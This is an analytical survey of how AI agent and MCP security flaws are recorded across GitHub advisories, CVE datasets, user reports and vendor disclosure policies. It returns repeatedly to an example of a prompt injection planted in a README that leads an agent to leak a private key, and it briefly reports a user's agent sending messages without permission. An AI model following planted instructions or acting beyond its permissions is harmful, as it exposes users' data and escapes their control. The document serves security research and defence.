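GitHub publishes its advisories in the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which describes affected software by package and version. The OSV project, whose tools Google hosts, collects records in this format and offers them through a public search service and a scanner. OSV's *Data sources* lists GitHub's database and databases for Python, Go, Rust and several Linux distributions. Chang and Catlin, who work on OSV at Google and on the Advisory Database at GitHub, note that republishing in this format makes the data available to people who don't use Dependabot.

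According to OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OSV lists individual affected versions for many packages, links code changes to releases, and works out which identifiers refer to the same flaw. It does not normally correct a record's content, and it refers people who find an error to the original database. If GitHub's entry gives the wrong versions for the file server, OSV's copy will probably give them too, so a match in both databases counts as only one piece of evidence.

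GitHub imports from the Python and Rust databases, and OSV imports from all three, so researchers risk counting one flaw several times here too. OSV drops withdrawn records from its search results but keeps them in its downloadable data, so researchers have to remove them before counting entries in the download.

### Fast and slow routes, 2022 to 2025

For advisories published after June 2022, Segal and colleagues found that GitHub reviewed half of the repository advisories within 11 hours of publication and half of the NVD entries within 20 hours of their arrival in its database. GitHub reviewed 95% of repository advisories within five days, but only 78% of NVD entries.

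The median time from the release of a patched version to GitHub's review was 2 days for repository advisories and 28 days for NVD entries. This suggests that most of the usual delay on the NVD route occurs before an entry reaches GitHub. The delay matters because anyone can compare the patched code with the old code and work out the flaw, while users who have not been alerted may still run the old version.

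Segal and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the process. Imagine a single clerk who handles advisories in order of arrival. Repository advisories go straight to the clerk's queue. NVD-first advisories spend a random time in a waiting room, where they don't hold each other up, and then join the same queue. The average time from patch to review is

T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day, μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day, p is the share that takes the NVD route, and 1/μ₂ is the average delay on that route. With the fitted values, the review queue takes 1/(3.433 − 3.413) = 50 days and the NVD route adds an average of 0.474/0.006 = 79 days across all advisories, for a total of 129. If only 10% of advisories took the NVD route, the overall average would fall to about 67 days.

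The model shows how two routes can have different delays even if GitHub's staff favour neither, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The researchers chose the two service rates to reproduce the observed averages, and a queue of this kind with an average wait of 50 days has a median wait of about 35, far above the 2 days they measured for repository advisories. To validate the model, they compared each advisory's place in the order of arrival with its place in the order of review, in real and simulated data, and found no difference (p = 1.0). If the test used signed differences, the model could not have failed it, because places gained and lost in a list always cancel out.

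The 10% scenario also assumes that projects can switch routes. Of the repositories with repository advisories, 69% had a written security policy, compared with 40% of the others. An abandoned tool server may have no maintainer to publish an advisory.

The model partly predicted what happened next. Its clerk is busy 99.4% of the time, so 0.3% more arrivals would double the wait in the queue from 50 to 100 days. Actual arrivals grew by far more than 0.3%.

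### The surge of 2026

The follow-up study *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 35,774 reviewed advisories in the database on 23 September 2026. Of these, 10,492 dated from 2026, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. OpenClaw contributed 629 of the 2026 advisories, more than any other project but only 6% of the year's total. GitHub's own figure for 2025 is higher, at 4,101, because GitHub counts advisories by review date and so includes 367 for older flaws that its staff reviewed that year.

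GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, the most in its history, but still fell behind. Between January and May, private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week to more than 3,000, and repository advisories rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000. At that pace, maintainers publish over ten times as many advisories in a month as GitHub reviewed in May. Many of these may concern software outside the supported ecosystems, but the gap is large enough that searching the global database cannot replace checking the project's own advisory page.

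The follow-up study appears to show that reviews nevertheless became faster. It focuses on 469 advisories whose fixes carry traces of AI coding agents and compares them with 12,951 other advisories from the same months, weighted mostly toward 2026. For these comparison advisories, the mean delay between publication at the source and GitHub's review was 19.45 days, compared with 35.23 days for advisories from July 2022 to August 2025.

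| | July 2022 to August 2025 | Comparison advisories, mostly 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share from repository advisories | 44.3% | 80.1% |
| Mean delay, repository route | 23.79 days | 19.67 days |
| Mean delay, NVD route | 44.34 days | 18.59 days |
| Mean delay, both routes | 35.23 days | 19.45 days |
| Median delay, repository route | 0.45 days | 6.00 days |
| Median delay, NVD route | 1.10 days | 7.42 days |

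The change of route accounts for about 7.4 days of the 15.8-day fall in the mean, a little under half. The share of repository advisories rose by 35.8 percentage points, which would have lowered the mean by 0.358 × (44.34 − 23.79) ≈ 7.4 days if each route had stayed as slow as it was in the earlier period. The other 8.4 days come from lower means within the two routes. Segal and colleagues publish this type of calculation only for the advisories with traces of coding agents, where the change of route accounts for 7.84 of 13.28 days, or 59%.

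The "just under half" figure holds only if the earlier period's delays are the baseline. In the later period the two routes were about equally slow, and with those delays the same shift would have raised the mean by 0.4 days.

The typical advisory waited much longer for review in 2026, even though the mean wait was lower. GitHub reviewed 70% of repository advisories within a day in the earlier period and 21% in the later one. A few extremely late reviews, including one after 2,319 days, inflated the earlier mean. When the researchers cap every delay at 91.9 days, the earlier mean drops to 8.25 days, and their figures imply a mean of about 18 days for the comparison advisories.

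The median review delay for repository advisories outside the coding-agent group rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 5.7 in May and 41.4 in September. These figures exclude advisories that still had no review on the day of collection. GitHub's documentation still lists a review time of up to 72 hours.

GitHub says it prioritizes critical issues, but Segal and colleagues found that reviews in 2026 ran roughly in order of publication. They didn't test whether GitHub reviewed critical flaws sooner, so both accounts may be partly true. GitHub also says the quality of reviewed advisories has not suffered. Its only figure on quality is that a steady 91–94% of incoming CVE requests end in an identifier, which doesn't measure errors in reviewed advisories.

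### What the database covers for agents

Coverage is strongest for open-source agents and tool servers that people install as packages from supported ecosystems, such as pip for Python and npm for JavaScript. If the file server is an npm package, a reviewed advisory can list the versions that read files outside the repository and the version to install instead. The flaw doesn't qualify for review if no package exists and users copy the server's code from its source repository.

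Dependabot alerts reach fewer people than the advisories do, because Dependabot checks only the packages that a repository depends on. If a developer installs the file server on a laptop and connects it to an agent without listing it in any project, they get no alert, even if GitHub has reviewed the advisory.

Closed products appear in GitHub's advisory database mainly as copies of NVD entries. Microsoft 365 Copilot isn't a package in a supported ecosystem, so an imported entry for its EchoLeak vulnerability would add only another identifier to the CVE record. A flaw in a hosted service can't enter the database if it never gets a CVE identifier and the product has no public repository.

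Models fit GitHub's advisory scheme as poorly as they fit CVE records, and none of its twelve ecosystems is a registry of model weights. Configuration problems fit even less well, because GitHub defines a vulnerability as a problem in a project's code. If a developer gives a securely written file server access to the whole home directory, the maintainer has no vulnerability to announce.

GitHub also publishes separate advisories for malicious packages, which the CVE rules largely exclude and which could include a tool server written to steal keys. It published 7,197 of these advisories in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Its documentation still says they cover only npm, but *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* reports that they now extend beyond it. The documentation also says that Dependabot sends no alerts about malware, but GitHub's review of 2025 says users can turn them on.

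### What maintainers know and what they control

Maintainers are well placed to say what is wrong with their code because they know when they introduced a function, which releases contain it and how people normally run the software. An outsider has to work this out. GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE* warns that inaccurate information is much more likely when someone obtains a CVE identifier without the maintainer's involvement. This claim is plausible, though GitHub has an interest in persuading maintainers to use its service.

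Maintainers who know their code well may still not know how to write an advisory. Segal and colleagues found that at least half of the people credited on repository advisories had no earlier credit, while the median on other advisories was 33 earlier credits. An inexperienced maintainer might enter the repository's name instead of the package's name, and if no curator notices, the alerts may never reach the people who use the package.

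Maintainers also decide whether to publish an advisory. If the file server's author fixes the path check in an ordinary update and never publishes the draft advisory, the database lists no vulnerabilities for the project. Advisory counts therefore need the same caution as CVE counts, and OpenClaw's 629 advisories partly reflect its maintainers' willingness to publish them.

Severity is harder to check than the affected versions because scoring depends on judgement, as the two scores for EchoLeak show. The maintainer normally proposes the score, and a curator checks it. NIST no longer routinely adds a second score, so the maintainer's rating may be the only one an assessor finds. Anyone can suggest a different severity for the entry in the global database, which received 675 community improvements of all kinds in 2025. The maintainer controls the original advisory in the project's repository,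 so that advisory and the database entry can show different ratings for the same flaw.

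## Studies that classify agent vulnerability reports

Several research groups have collected CVE records, advisories and user reports about agents and sorted them by type, severity or location. Their percentages depend on how the researchers searched and on what maintainers, vendors and users had chosen to publish, so they may not hold for agents in general.

### Finding the right records

In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched CVE records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026 for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol". They found 119 records, and 108 remained after they removed duplicates and entries marked as reserved or rejected.

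The letters MCP also appear in records about chip packaging, Linux kernel drivers, industrial control systems and healthcare. He and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of all 108 valid hits and kept only the 36 that mentioned MCP in connection with AI. They then removed 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24 records in the final dataset. Counting all 108 hits would have overstated the number of MCP vulnerabilities by a factor of 4.5.

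A search can also miss relevant records, and this error is harder to notice because the search never returns a record that lacks the search term. Suppose the record for the README example's file server says only that the program reads files outside its directory. Neither search term would match, so the study would omit the flaw before anyone could review it.

He and colleagues compared their dataset with advisories from Anthropic, GitHub and two security companies to catch such gaps. They claim to have kept all known high-severity cases, but their list lacks CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the mcp-remote tool, and CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in the official MCP Inspector. They mention both flaws in the paper, and either they or a source they cite calls them critical.

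Two researchers also reviewed 30 of the 84 records that the filter removed. According to the paper, both found all 30 exclusions correct, but it also gives their agreement as 96.7%, or 29 out of 30. Even a perfect result would not rule out errors, because if six of the 84 exclusions were wrong, a random sample of 30 would miss all six about 6% of the time.

Less ambiguous search terms return fewer irrelevant advisories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's Advisory Database for a longer list of words, including the names of models, vendors and agent frameworks. They found 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, affecting 133 packages, and then checked by hand what each package does. Only 35 of the advisories (12%) affected packages whose main purpose has nothing to do with language models. The share of irrelevant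 results for "MCP" was two-thirds, probably because "MCP" is more ambiguous than a name like "langchain", which has only one meaning.

GitHub's advisories have no field that marks whether a language model is involved, so every research group has to repeat this classification by hand and will use different criteria. Shifat and colleagues put another 34 advisories in a "possible" group, for databases and workflow tools that often support language models but also work without them. Their ranking of weakness types still covers all 295 advisories, including the 35 on unrelated packages.

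### How severe the published flaws are

Of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities, He and colleagues list 14 as critical and 7 as high. That makes 21 of 24, or 87.5%. With so few records, chance alone could move this figure a good deal. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how much, and it works reasonably well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.875), n is the number of records (24), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.955 ± 0.155)/1.160, or about 69% to 96%.

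The 24 records are flaws that somebody found, reported and thought worth a CVE identifier, not a random sample of all MCP flaws, so the interval is not the right measure of uncertainty. If people often skip the identifier for minor flaws, the true share of severe flaws is lower than 87.5% and may be below 69%. Collecting more records of the same kind would narrow the interval but not remove this bias.

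Other collections offer some evidence of this bias. OpenClaw's maintainers publish advisories freely, often without a CVE identifier. Suwansathit and colleagues rate the gateway as the agent's riskiest component, yet only 54 of its 121 advisories (45%) are of critical or high severity, compared with about 65% in the collection of Shifat and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the programs differ, but it is consistent with severe flaws making up a smaller share where publishing is easy.

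The severity ratings in the MCP dataset are also less reliable than the total suggests. He and colleagues call two flaws in Anthropic's Git server critical, but their reference list gives them CVSS version 3 scores of 8.1 and 7.1, which are high, and version 4 scores of 6.4 and 6.3, which are medium. Using the version 4 scores would lower the share of critical and high flaws from 87.5% to 79%. The reference list also marks two other records as unpublished or under review, although the last filtering step should have removed unconfirmed entries.

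The dataset is of little use for studying trends. Of its 24 records, 20 came with only a year, which the researchers' software converted to 1 January. This accounts for most or all of the apparent bursts of 14 disclosures in January 2025 and 7 in January 2026. He and colleagues give this explanation for the first burst but describe the second as a clear one. Only four records had exact dates, and three of those are from September and December, so at least six of the seven January 2026 records must also have had only a year. Published CVE records normally include an exact publication date, so a later version of the dataset could fix this.

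### Where the flaws are

Sixteen of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities belong to three familiar types. Seven are command injections, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command that the computer runs. Five are path traversals, like the file server's missing check, and four allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on the machine. The first and last types overlap, because a successful command injection usually lets the attacker run code. He and colleagues trace 18 of the 24 flaws to software that failed to check its input.

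Eleven of the flaws are in MCP servers, eight in clients and five in software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build servers and clients. According to the paper, servers suffer from command injection, remote code execution and path traversal, while clients and SDKs tend to have problems with access, credentials and web connections. The list of records in its appendix only partly supports this. All five path traversal flaws are in servers, but only three of the eleven command injection and remote code execution flaws are, and the other eight are in clients and SDKs. Someone who relied on the paper's contrast would look for this most dangerous type of flaw mainly in servers.

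Advisories about a single agent can show more precisely where its flaws are. Suwansathit and colleagues classify OpenClaw's advisories along two axes, one of which covers ten places where an attacker can interact with the agent. The message channels have 119 advisories, almost as many as the gateway. The policy that decides which commands may run has 77, the interface through which the agent calls its tools has 69, the containers that should confine the agent have 39, and the distribution of plugins and skills has 28. (A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability.) The context window, which holds everything the model reads, accounts for only 2.3% of the total.

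The other axis has six stages of an attack. Five come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers added a sixth, "context manipulation", in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that it makes the tool calls the attacker wants. A grid marks the stages at which each place is open to attack. However, the paper breaks down the number of advisories only by place, so readers cannot tell how many of the 470 involved context manipulation.

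The study's main finding is that each component of OpenClaw has its own rules for whom and what to trust, with no common policy across them. OpenClaw takes instructions through 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each platform separately checks whether a sender is on the list of approved people. In 13 advisories, that code accepted a display name or username, which people can change, when it should have required a permanent account number. One of the project's automated tests checked that approval by username worked, and the fix changed the test to check that such approval fails.

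Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. If they are right, the number of advisories partly reflects how the developers organised their code. The same mistake in a shared function might have produced a single advisory, although it would have exposed just as many users.

Counting advisories can also make a problem look smaller than it is. Three advisories on the gateway and the component that runs commands are each rated moderate or high. No single advisory shows that the flaws together let an outsider without a password run commands on the user's computer. The attack works because each component relies on another to have checked the request.

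The researchers compared the code before and after individual fixes, which makes their account of the design more convincing than a table of labels would be. It is less clear that the account holds for all 470 advisories. The detailed analysis still uses the February numbers, such as 35 advisories for the message channels when the April total is 119, so it seems to be based mainly on the first 190 advisories. The paper has no limitations section and doesn't report whether a second person would have classified the advisories the same way.

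### What users and developers report

People who run agents notice problems that never lead to an advisory. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw, covering January to July 2026. Two language models independently picked out posts that might concern security. The researchers read the 1,218 posts that both models picked and kept 162. They also collected 358 issues (public bug reports or change requests) with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern.

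They then matched each report with one or more weakness types from the CWE catalogue. This produced 521 instances of 59 types, which they grouped into eight categories.

| Category | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including untrusted skills | 61 | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected credentials | 35 | 6.7% |
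| Network exposure | 22 | 4.2% |
| Excessive use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 18 | 3.5% |

These percentages are shares of labels. Reddit posts received about 2.0 labels each and GitHub issues about 1.1, so Reddit supplied 47% of the reports but 63% of the labels. The injection category also combines different problems. Its most common type is improper input validation, and Akhond and colleagues note that Reddit users mostly worried about prompt injection, while GitHub issues more often described missing checks in the code.

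The researchers treated all of this as reported concerns and did not test whether any of it was exploitable. Some posts describe personal experience. One user's agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, and another's got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Other posts repeat claims about exposed installations that the writer had probably read elsewhere, so several posts may come from one news story. The remark in the paper's title about a malicious email describes an attack that could happen. A high number of Reddit posts about a problem can therefore mean that it is common, or only that many people have heard of it.

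Two annotators assigned exactly the same labels to 95% of the posts and 97% of the issues. The classification is therefore consistent, but the posts themselves may be mistaken. The filter may also have missed many relevant posts. The researchers checked 200 posts that both language models had rejected and found nothing relevant, but with a sample of that size, up to about 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. That is about 360 of the roughly 24,000 posts the filter removed, more than twice the number in the study. Akhond and colleagues accordingly call their counts lower bounds.

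Even so, the posts contain information that advisories lack about how people actually set up their agents. The comments contained 543 pieces of security advice, of which 27% were about restricting the agent's access and 17% about isolating it from the rest of the computer. Akhond and colleagues infer that users are making up for the lack of safeguards that OpenClaw should include by default.

### One attack in different collections

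Suppose text planted in a README leads an agent to fetch a private key through a server that doesn't check file paths. Whether this gets an entry depends largely on who has to act to create one.

| Collection | Who has to act | How the attack would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| MCP dataset of He and colleagues | Someone obtains a CVE identifier, and the record mentions MCP | Path traversal in a server |
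| OpenClaw advisories of Suwansathit and colleagues | OpenClaw's maintainers publish an advisory, if the faulty file tool is their own | A flaw in the interface to the agent's tools |
| Advisories relabelled by Shifat and colleagues | GitHub lists an advisory that contains one of the search terms | Path traversal, with prompt injection as a second label if the text describes the README |
| Reddit posts in Akhond and colleagues | The user notices the leak and writes about it | Exposure of sensitive data |
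| GitHub issues in Akhond and colleagues | Someone opens an issue, and it gets a security label | Missing validation of a file path |

Only two of the five rows have an obvious place to record the README. A Reddit user might mention the README without knowing about the faulty path check, and a developer who reports the path check might not realize that a README can trigger it. Someone who added up the five collections could count the same attack five times, under three or four names.

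### Why totals for OpenClaw disagree

Published totals for OpenClaw's vulnerabilities range from about 10 to more than 600. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, cites public trackers that listed more than 100 advisories and more than 10 published CVEs by April 2026. It also says that vendors reported larger numbers using different rules for combining entries.

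| Total | What it includes | Up to |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Published CVEs, in Li and colleagues | April 2026 |
| More than 100 | Advisories in public trackers, in Li and colleagues | April 2026 |
| 73 | Advisories on OpenClaw, in Suwansathit and colleagues | 16 February 2026 |
| 223 | The same | 28 February 2026 |
| 470 | The same | 15 April 2026 |
| 629 | OpenClaw advisories that GitHub had reviewed, in Segal and colleagues | 23 September 2026 |

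OpenClaw has fewer CVEs than advisories mostly because its maintainers often don't request a CVE. The CVE count can therefore rise without any new flaws if another CNA later assigns identifiers to old advisories.

The date of the count matters almost as much. The total tripled in the last twelve days of February, so careful counts made two weeks apart could differ by a factor of three.

The choice of tracker is harder to assess. Its own description gives its contents as "more than 100", so it probably didn't list all 470 advisories. It probably had a stricter rule for inclusion or lagged behind the project, but Li and colleagues don't explain which.

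Subtracting 470 from 629 also doesn't give the number of advisories that OpenClaw published after April, because one total comes from the project's own advisories and the other includes only those that GitHub's curators had reviewed. By September, those reviews typically took weeks.

Counting malicious skills as vulnerabilities can inflate the totals further. Li and colleagues treat them as one of six categories of OpenClaw vulnerability and cite a final count of 1,184 from the ClawHavoc campaign. The CVE rules would mostly exclude such skills, as they do malicious tool servers. The count also rose as scans covered more skills. An early audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. A later scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, a smaller share of about 8%.

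A total for OpenClaw is therefore usable only if it comes with its unit, its tracker and its date.

### Whether few advisories on prompt injection mean a small risk

Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern the context window, and the MCP dataset has no category for prompt injection. Li and colleagues list prompt injection as a category of vulnerability but give no CVE identifier for it, although they give several for other categories. Yet *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey of threats by Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), discusses prompt injection first. One could conclude that researchers worry too much about prompt injection and that it causes few problems in practice.

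This conclusion assumes that prompt injection risks lead to advisories about as readily as other risks do. That seems to be false, partly because advisories describe the code that needs fixing and often omit how an attacker reaches it. To test this, Shifat and colleagues reread a random sample of 100 advisories on packages connected with language models. They labelled each advisory using a list of ten risks for language model applications published by the OWASP Foundation, a software security organisation. Prompt injection played a part in 18 of the advisories. The Wilson interval for this share is about 12% to 27%, so even its lower end is several times the 2.3% for OpenClaw's context window.

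The weakness types on these 18 advisories were mostly ordinary, such as command injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser. In 10 of the 18, the application also used the model's output without checking it. The official record correctly describes the missing check, but someone searching by weakness type would not learn that an attacker could exploit it by writing to the model. The two annotators agreed fairly well before discussing their differences, with a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

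The OpenClaw study has the same problem. Suwansathit and colleagues mention that unfiltered Slack messages can carry prompt injections to the agent, but they classify these under message channels. The 11 advisories therefore cover flaws in only one of the several places where prompt injection can start.

Audits can also find prompt injection problems that seldom lead to an advisory because no update would fix them. *ACaM* (2026), which describes a method for auditing agents directly, reports that prompt injection through outside content was the most common kind of finding. *Agent-Fence* (2026), which compares several agent designs, concludes that many of the most severe weaknesses are "not bugs to be patched" but consequences of what the designers decided to trust.

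Security advisories also cover skills poorly. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, with prompt injection as one of four categories. About 87% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it caught about 83% of the vulnerable skills. Correcting for both errors gives 0.261 × 0.867/0.825, or about 27%, which is more than 8,000 vulnerable skills. The OpenClaw collection has 28 advisories on plugins and skills. Wang and colleagues credit Cisco with what is almost certainly the same result, 26% of about 31,000 skills, so a reader could easily mistake one scan for two.

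There is also a good case that ordinary security problems are the most common. Shifat and colleagues found only familiar coding errors, such as injection and unsafe handling of data, in software built on language models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the labels came from a catalogue of known types and could hardly reveal a new one. But Akhond and colleagues, who studied Reddit complaints, also found that access control problems were the most common. Reddit users can complain about anything, whether or not a patch exists, so these data don't have the bias towards fixable flaws that affects advisories.

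Direct audits may also exaggerate the risk of prompt injection. Any agent that reads a file could take in planted instructions, so an automated tool can report this weakness almost everywhere. *ACaM* reports that its largest source of false positives was agents reading their own internal files. It also ranks code execution and exposed credentials as the most severe findings. A planted instruction does much less harm when the surrounding software is sound. For example, a file server with a proper path check won't return the private key even if the model requests it.

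Ordinary flaws probably make up most of what maintainers can find and fix, so someone deciding what to patch should start with them. But the small number of advisories on prompt injection is poor evidence that the risk is small. An advisory for a missing path check may not mention that instructions in a README can exploit it, and a model's tendency to follow those instructions usually produces no advisory. None of these studies measured how often attackers use ordinary flaws or prompt injection.

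Better labels would remove part of the disagreement. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities that separates "LLM-in-the-loop" flaws from those in the wider "LLM ecosystem". If CVE records and advisories carried a similar label, researchers would not have to reread every entry to count the flaws that an attacker reaches through a model.

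## Vendor documentation and disclosure policies

What a vendor accepts as a vulnerability partly determines whether a report about an agent leads to an advisory or a CVE record. Vendors set this out in disclosure policies and describe their products' risks in several other kinds of document. Outsiders can check only some of these statements.

### Six kinds of document

| Document | What the vendor states in it | What an outsider can test |
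|---|---|---|
| Security advisory | Which versions have a flaw and which one repairs it | The flaw and the fix, if the software runs on the outsider's own machine |
| Product security page | Which threats the product guards against and how to set it up | Specific controls, such as a login requirement |
| Release notes | What changed in a version | The change, if the code is public |
| System card | How a new model performed in the developer's tests | Similar attacks on the released model, but seldom the same tests |
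| Protocol specification | What conforming software must do | Whether a particular program does it |
| Bug bounty rules | Which reports the vendor accepts and pays for | Whether the vendor keeps to them, by submitting a report |

HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* is a product security page for a server that connects agents to Vault, the company's store for passwords and keys. HashiCorp recommends limiting the server to local access, and anyone who installs it can check whether it accepts connections from other machines. The claim that the server can "help keep tool execution safe and controlled" is too vague to test. HashiCorp excludes the underlying model and its inherent vulnerabilities from the threat model, so customers can't learn from this page whether a model with access to Vault would follow instructions planted in a README.

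Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with major models, and some cards report how often prompt injection attacks succeeded in testing, which CVE records and advisories leave out. The rate depends on the attacks the developer chose, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. It also describes the model at release, and an agent built on that model may later get new tools or a different filter. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that a deployed agent is secure, though a high rate is more credible because developers have little reason to exaggerate it.

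Security fixes can be hard to find in release notes. The blog post *Anthropic's MCP Changelog Reads Like a Bug Bounty in Slow Motion* claims that MCP's maintainers have been listing such fixes as routine items for a year. If that is right, searching the notes for "security" would miss some of them, and only comparing the code would find them all.

Bug bounty programs pay outsiders for valid reports, so their rules influence where researchers look. The Model Context Protocol project pays only for flaws in the SDKs that Anthropic maintains, not for flaws in its reference servers, which it offers as teaching examples. Researchers have found flaws in the reference Git server even without a bounty.

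### Undated pages and silent edits

A vendor's statement is better evidence when readers can tell its date. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) accompanies the 25 November 2025 edition of the specification, so an assessor can cite that edition and see that it predates the removal of sessions in July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol project's page on vulnerability reports has no date, so a reader can't tell whether the maintainers wrote an exclusion before or after somebody reported the behaviour it excludes. The page summarises a policy that the project keeps in full in SECURITY.md, a file in its public repository. That file is better evidence than the page because the repository's history shows each change.

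Researchers can also get the dates of policy changes wrong. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used the Internet Archive and the change logs of bounty platforms to trace changes in disclosure policies. They report that Asana first accepted prompt injection reports in 2020, giving March in one passage and June in another. Both dates are doubtful because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022. Asana may have added the note about prompt injection later to a page that kept its original date.

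### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies, up to August 2025, of 264 companies taken from the analyst firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and security.txt files, the standard place for websites to list a security contact. For 96 companies (36%) they found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bounty program, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 offered only a contact address.

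Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among model suppliers, the share was 48%. Data science and machine learning platforms were the least open to reports of any kind, and 68% had no reporting channel.

The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular types of report.

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
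| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output that the model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The denominators are small because they include only policies that mention the type of report. For prompt injection, the 71% is 10 of 14 mentions. Of the 264 vendors, about 4% explicitly accept such reports and about 95% don't mention them. The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, apparently from dividing the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions. The correct figure is 14%, and it would double to 29% if one vendor switched from excluding these reports to accepting them.

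Vendors more readily accept reports that describe the damage than reports that describe the technique. Under most of these policies, a report that an agent gives a stranger's private key to an attacker has a good chance of being accepted, but a report of the same attack might fail if it says that the model follows instructions in a README. Some vendors explicitly accept AI flaws only if the researcher shows that the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

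The most common reasons for exclusion were a lack of demonstrated impact (eight vendors) and the view that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five vendors objected that testers can't reliably reproduce the behaviour, and two objected that nobody can patch it. Google argued that jailbreaking affects only the user's own session and that a complete remedy may be impossible. The first argument is weaker for agents, because an agent's session can include other people's mail or a company's database.

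Bounty amounts may be another sign of how seriously vendors take these reports. Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same pay scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for other flaws.

These figures are now more than a year old, and policies were changing quickly when the study ended. At least 20 companies revised their rules on AI in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025. Seven of those addressed AI vulnerabilities for the first time. The share of vendors that mention them is probably above 18% now.

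### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors (17%) proactive because these companies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and usually give definitions, examples or separate severity ratings. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or types of attack to their existing rules with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI issues to a separate form or address and pay no rewards for reports sent there.

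The policies of the largest group, 115 vendors (44%), don't mention AI, but these vendors don't necessarily refuse reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, had no AI rules in its policy but published an advisory about a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 of these vendors use bounty platforms such as HackerOne, whose forms include categories for AI flaws. A researcher can select "prompt injection" on the form without knowing whether the vendor will accept the report.

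The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are labelled "restrictive", which is misleading because only seven of them refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, and many of them may be young companies without a security process yet. An assessor should treat the two groups differently, because the lack of a reporting channel doesn't show what a vendor has decided about AI, as an explicit refusal does.

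The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports total 53 companies with a stated position on AI, five more than the study's count of 48 that mention AI vulnerabilities. The study may have counted companies that exclude a whole AI product separately from those that exclude a type of attack.

### How the policies compare with incidents and research

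Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 260 papers from four security conferences, dated 2020 to 2024. The incidents run to December 2024 and involve 47 of the vendors.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. Much of this difference comes from the choice of sources. The database records harm of any kind and relies heavily on news coverage, while disclosure policies are meant to collect reports of security flaws. Vendors often fix these flaws quietly, so the flaws seldom appear in the news. The papers come from security conferences and mostly study attacks on models, so their topics are closer to those of the policies than to those of the incidents.

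The researchers also conclude that vendors addressed AI flaws later than academics did. Their clearest example is model extraction. Academics published the first such attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly put it in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The overall timing is harder to interpret, because a vendor may have accepted AI flaws under general rules for years before mentioning them. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, though its length is uncertain because the date for Asana is doubtful.

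### The dispute over MCP's design

A policy can also keep a reported behaviour out of vulnerability databases. In April 2026, OX Security accused Anthropic in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* of building a critical vulnerability into MCP. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected".

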